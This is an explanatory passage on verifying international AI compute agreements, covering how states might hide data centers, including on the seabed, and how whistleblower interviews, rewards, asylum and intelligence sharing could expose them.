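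#### Smaller sites and deliberate hiding

A violator could spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites, each drawing about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They suggest that a determined government would accept such a split even if it made the run 30% more expensive. Eleven sites of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and each would be too small for Clymer's program to recognize. But each site would need its own builders and guards, and the sites would need fast links between them.

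Better algorithms will make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 40,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 after about 15 months. Chips also use less energy each year for the same work.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is concealing a data center, a verifier can't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. That range includes a cluster big enough for a 10²⁶-operation run in 90 days.

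Other sensors help mainly once the verifier suspects a particular site. The distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the data center, so intercepting the site's internet connection would reveal little. Vibration sensors can detect underground machinery that satellites can't see, but they have to be near the site, and the state can dampen the vibrations.

### Could a state hide a data center under the sea?

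A state violating an agreement could try to hide a data center in the ocean, where the water would carry away heat and block the view from space. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s this way.

Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft kept a steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule used only 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan.

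Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 capsules, spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. Existing submarine cables can easily carry that much power, and seawater would cool the chips. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour.

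Technicians can clean or reconnect a faulty cable on land but not inside a sealed capsule, so the state would need many spare chips and connections. This obstacle may be smaller than it seems from the figure, because Meta also reported that only three of its interruptions needed significant manual work. Still, broken parts would accumulate throughout the run. Teague and colleagues think only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost or speed would attempt it.

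#### Would anyone notice the heat or noise?

The warming of the sea surface depends on how much water flows past the capsules:

temperature rise = heat released per second ÷ (heat capacity of a cubic meter of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

For an extreme case, Teague and colleagues assume 200 megawatts of heat, a cluster 100 meters wide, and mixing through the top 10 meters of water. Warming a cubic meter of seawater by 1°C takes about 4 million joules, so a current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the rise to about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Most coastal currents are faster. In a calm lake, a similar calculation gives a rise of about 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a violator would avoid sheltered water.

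The capsules would also hum, because transformers vibrate at twice the frequency of the power supply. An underwater microphone might detect the sound from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometers from shore, so a foreign government would probably have to place its microphones inside it, either secretly or with permission. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar noise, so an underwater drone with sonar might have to confirm what was there.

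Construction is much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Making the capsules takes skills similar to those needed to build full-sized submarines, which between 14 and 17 countries can do. Satellites can watch the shipyards and use radar to spot a ship that has switched off its tracking signal. Repair visits would create more ship traffic.

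A state with its own shipyards and cable ships, such as China, would not need a foreign company that might reveal the project. It could also lay the cable before the agreement took effect, or describe it as part of a wind farm. Teague and colleagues still consider the sea a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries attract less attention and technicians can walk in. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore search on land first.

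### People who know about the site

Even if a government hides a data center from satellites, the people who build and run it will know about it. Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited for work on GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the builders, electricians, guards, suppliers and accountants who would also know about a secret data center. A careful government would use fewer people and choose them for loyalty, and it will need fewer still as AI does more of the engineering.

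#### Getting a message out

A host state can watch its employees, tap their phones and put spyware on their computers, so an anonymous website offers them little protection. Baker and colleagues instead propose regular in-person meetings. The agreement would require a state to send relevant employees to an office the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the state could not identify a whistleblower by the length of the visit.

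During a visit, the verifier could ask employees whether their employer's declarations match what they know. A worker at a server factory might not know about a secret data center but could notice that the company declared 30,000 chips in a year when it shipped 50,000.

This procedure would miss people who work at a site the government denies having, because the government would not send them. The verifier could look for them by comparing the visitors with published research, social media and the number of staff such a company normally has. It could also watch for experts who disappear from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb.

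Interviews can also help even when nobody is willing to reveal a violation, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict each other. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors could hypothetically help, but don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Both sides would agree on the interview questions beforehand to protect trade secrets, which would also give a guilty state time to prepare its employees.

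#### Protection and rewards

Baker and colleagues suggest offering money and asylum to engineers who might otherwise not risk blowing the whistle. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch.

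The commission pays these rewards out of the penalties. A verifier can't count on collecting a fine from a guilty government, so the members of an agreement would have to set money aside in advance. They could afford large rewards. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site cost $6.4 billion, and $100 million would be less than 2% of that. To discourage invented stories, the verifier should pay only after confirming the information.

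Money won't persuade many people whose families are still within the government's reach, so an offer of asylum should cover relatives too. Even informants who leave the country may not be safe. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a newspaper in London. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, abducted him and took him back to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. His evidence still reached the public, but his punishment was a warning to others who knew state secrets.

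#### Spies and defectors

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the suspected state's help. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. In September 2009, for example, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom.

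Baker and colleagues advise against giving an international body its own spies, because that would create new risks for every member. They expect smaller countries to rely on American intelligence about China and Chinese intelligence about the United States. But rivals have a reason to exaggerate each other's violations as well as to expose them. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government presented it to the UN Security Council in February 2003 to help justify war with Iraq.

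A tip from a spy or defector is most useful if it includes something that others can check, such as an address or the serial numbers of chips. Even an informant who knows very little can help. For example, a truck driver who has delivered cooling equipment to an abandoned mine can tell the verifier where to look.

### Which methods need the suspect's consent

The suspected government can simply forbid some of these methods, while others work without its permission:

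| Method | Does the suspect have to agree? | How it can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Records of foreign chipmakers and vendors | No, but the suppliers' governments do | Make chips at home or smuggle them |
| Inspections of its own chip factories | Yes | Refuse access or misreport output |
| Satellite images | No | Bury, disguise or divide the site |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes, to enter its airspace | Forbid flights |
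| Electricity records | Yes, unless spies obtain them | Generate power off the grid |
| Microphones and drones in its coastal waters | Yes, unless a foreign government sends them secretly | Patrol the area |
| Tips from people who have gone abroad | No | Threaten their relatives |
| Regular meetings and interviews with employees | Yes | Choose or coach the employees |
| Espionage | No | Use fewer people and watch them closely |
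| Inspections of a suspected site | Yes | Delay, refuse or remove evidence |

Methods that don't need the state's consent mostly produce suspicions. Even a clear satellite image of cooling towers can't show what the chips inside have done, so inspectors usually have to enter the building. Governments should therefore agree in advance that evidence gathered from outside can justify a short-notice inspection, including at a site the state has never declared.

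Members could also promise not to interfere with detection methods that work from outside. Wasil and colleagues point to the START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow agreed not to obstruct each other's monitoring of nuclear weapons. A similar clause in an AI agreement could forbid members from hiding large cooling systems or punishing people for contacting the verifier. If a state broke such a rule, the verifier would have a reason to demand access before finding any undeclared chips.

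Intelligence agencies may hesitate to share what they know, since a detailed accusation can reveal a source. To protect that source, they can sometimes give inspectors only a location, or evidence from a less sensitive source. The United States showed satellite photographs to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency before the agency demanded access to two North Korean sites in 1993.
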